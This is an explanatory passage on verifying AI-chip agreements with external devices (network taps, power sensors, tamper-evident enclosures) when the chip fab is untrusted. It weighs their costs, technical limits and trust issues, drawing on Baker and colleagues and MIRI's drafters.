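Inspectors could also deal with an untrusted fab by not relying on records produced by its chips. Baker and colleagues describe separate devices that inspectors could attach in the data centre. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, and other sensors would measure things like power use. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the owner said the chips were doing. A hidden circuit that made an accelerator falsify its records would then be much less useful.

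These devices could be added to accelerators already in use. Replacing chips that have flawed security features would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state afraid of getting caught. They hope that retrofits would take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

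Both sides would also have to trust the devices. The owner might suspect that they contained spying equipment, while the verifier would worry that the owner had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest using a simple design that both sides have examined, and tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors check at random. Inspectors would still have to watch the plant that made the devices' chips, but that would be much easier than watching an AI chip fab. A power sensor doesn't need a leading-edge process, and Puschner's blue team found every change on the three older chips it examined.

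Network taps are harder to build. The fastest links between accelerators carry around a terabyte per second through proprietary hardware, so tapping them would mean redesigning equipment next to the chips. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, but a tap that stored all of this traffic would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. It would have to save random samples or analyse the data as it arrived. It would also miss data sent between chips inside the same server.

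A chip's power draw doesn't translate simply into the amount of useful work it does, and its use of its computing capacity can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues therefore think power-monitoring devices suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing. Fitting one to each rack instead of each accelerator would require millions fewer devices but make the results less precise.

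A tamper-evident enclosure around a server is meant to show whether the owner has altered the hardware or connected extra cables after delivery. It can't reveal a Trojan that the fab put in the chip. But if the monitoring device is inside the enclosure and covers every connection out of it, the Trojan has fewer ways to affect the verifier's evidence.

Separate devices are therefore most useful when the verifier knows how many accelerators exist but does not trust their circuits. They do little about undeclared accelerators. Baker and colleagues also consider server enclosures that block prohibited work, as a second defence against secret data centres. A state that had hidden 60,000 good dies from inspectors could build its own servers without the enclosures, so the verifier would still need an accurate count from the fab.
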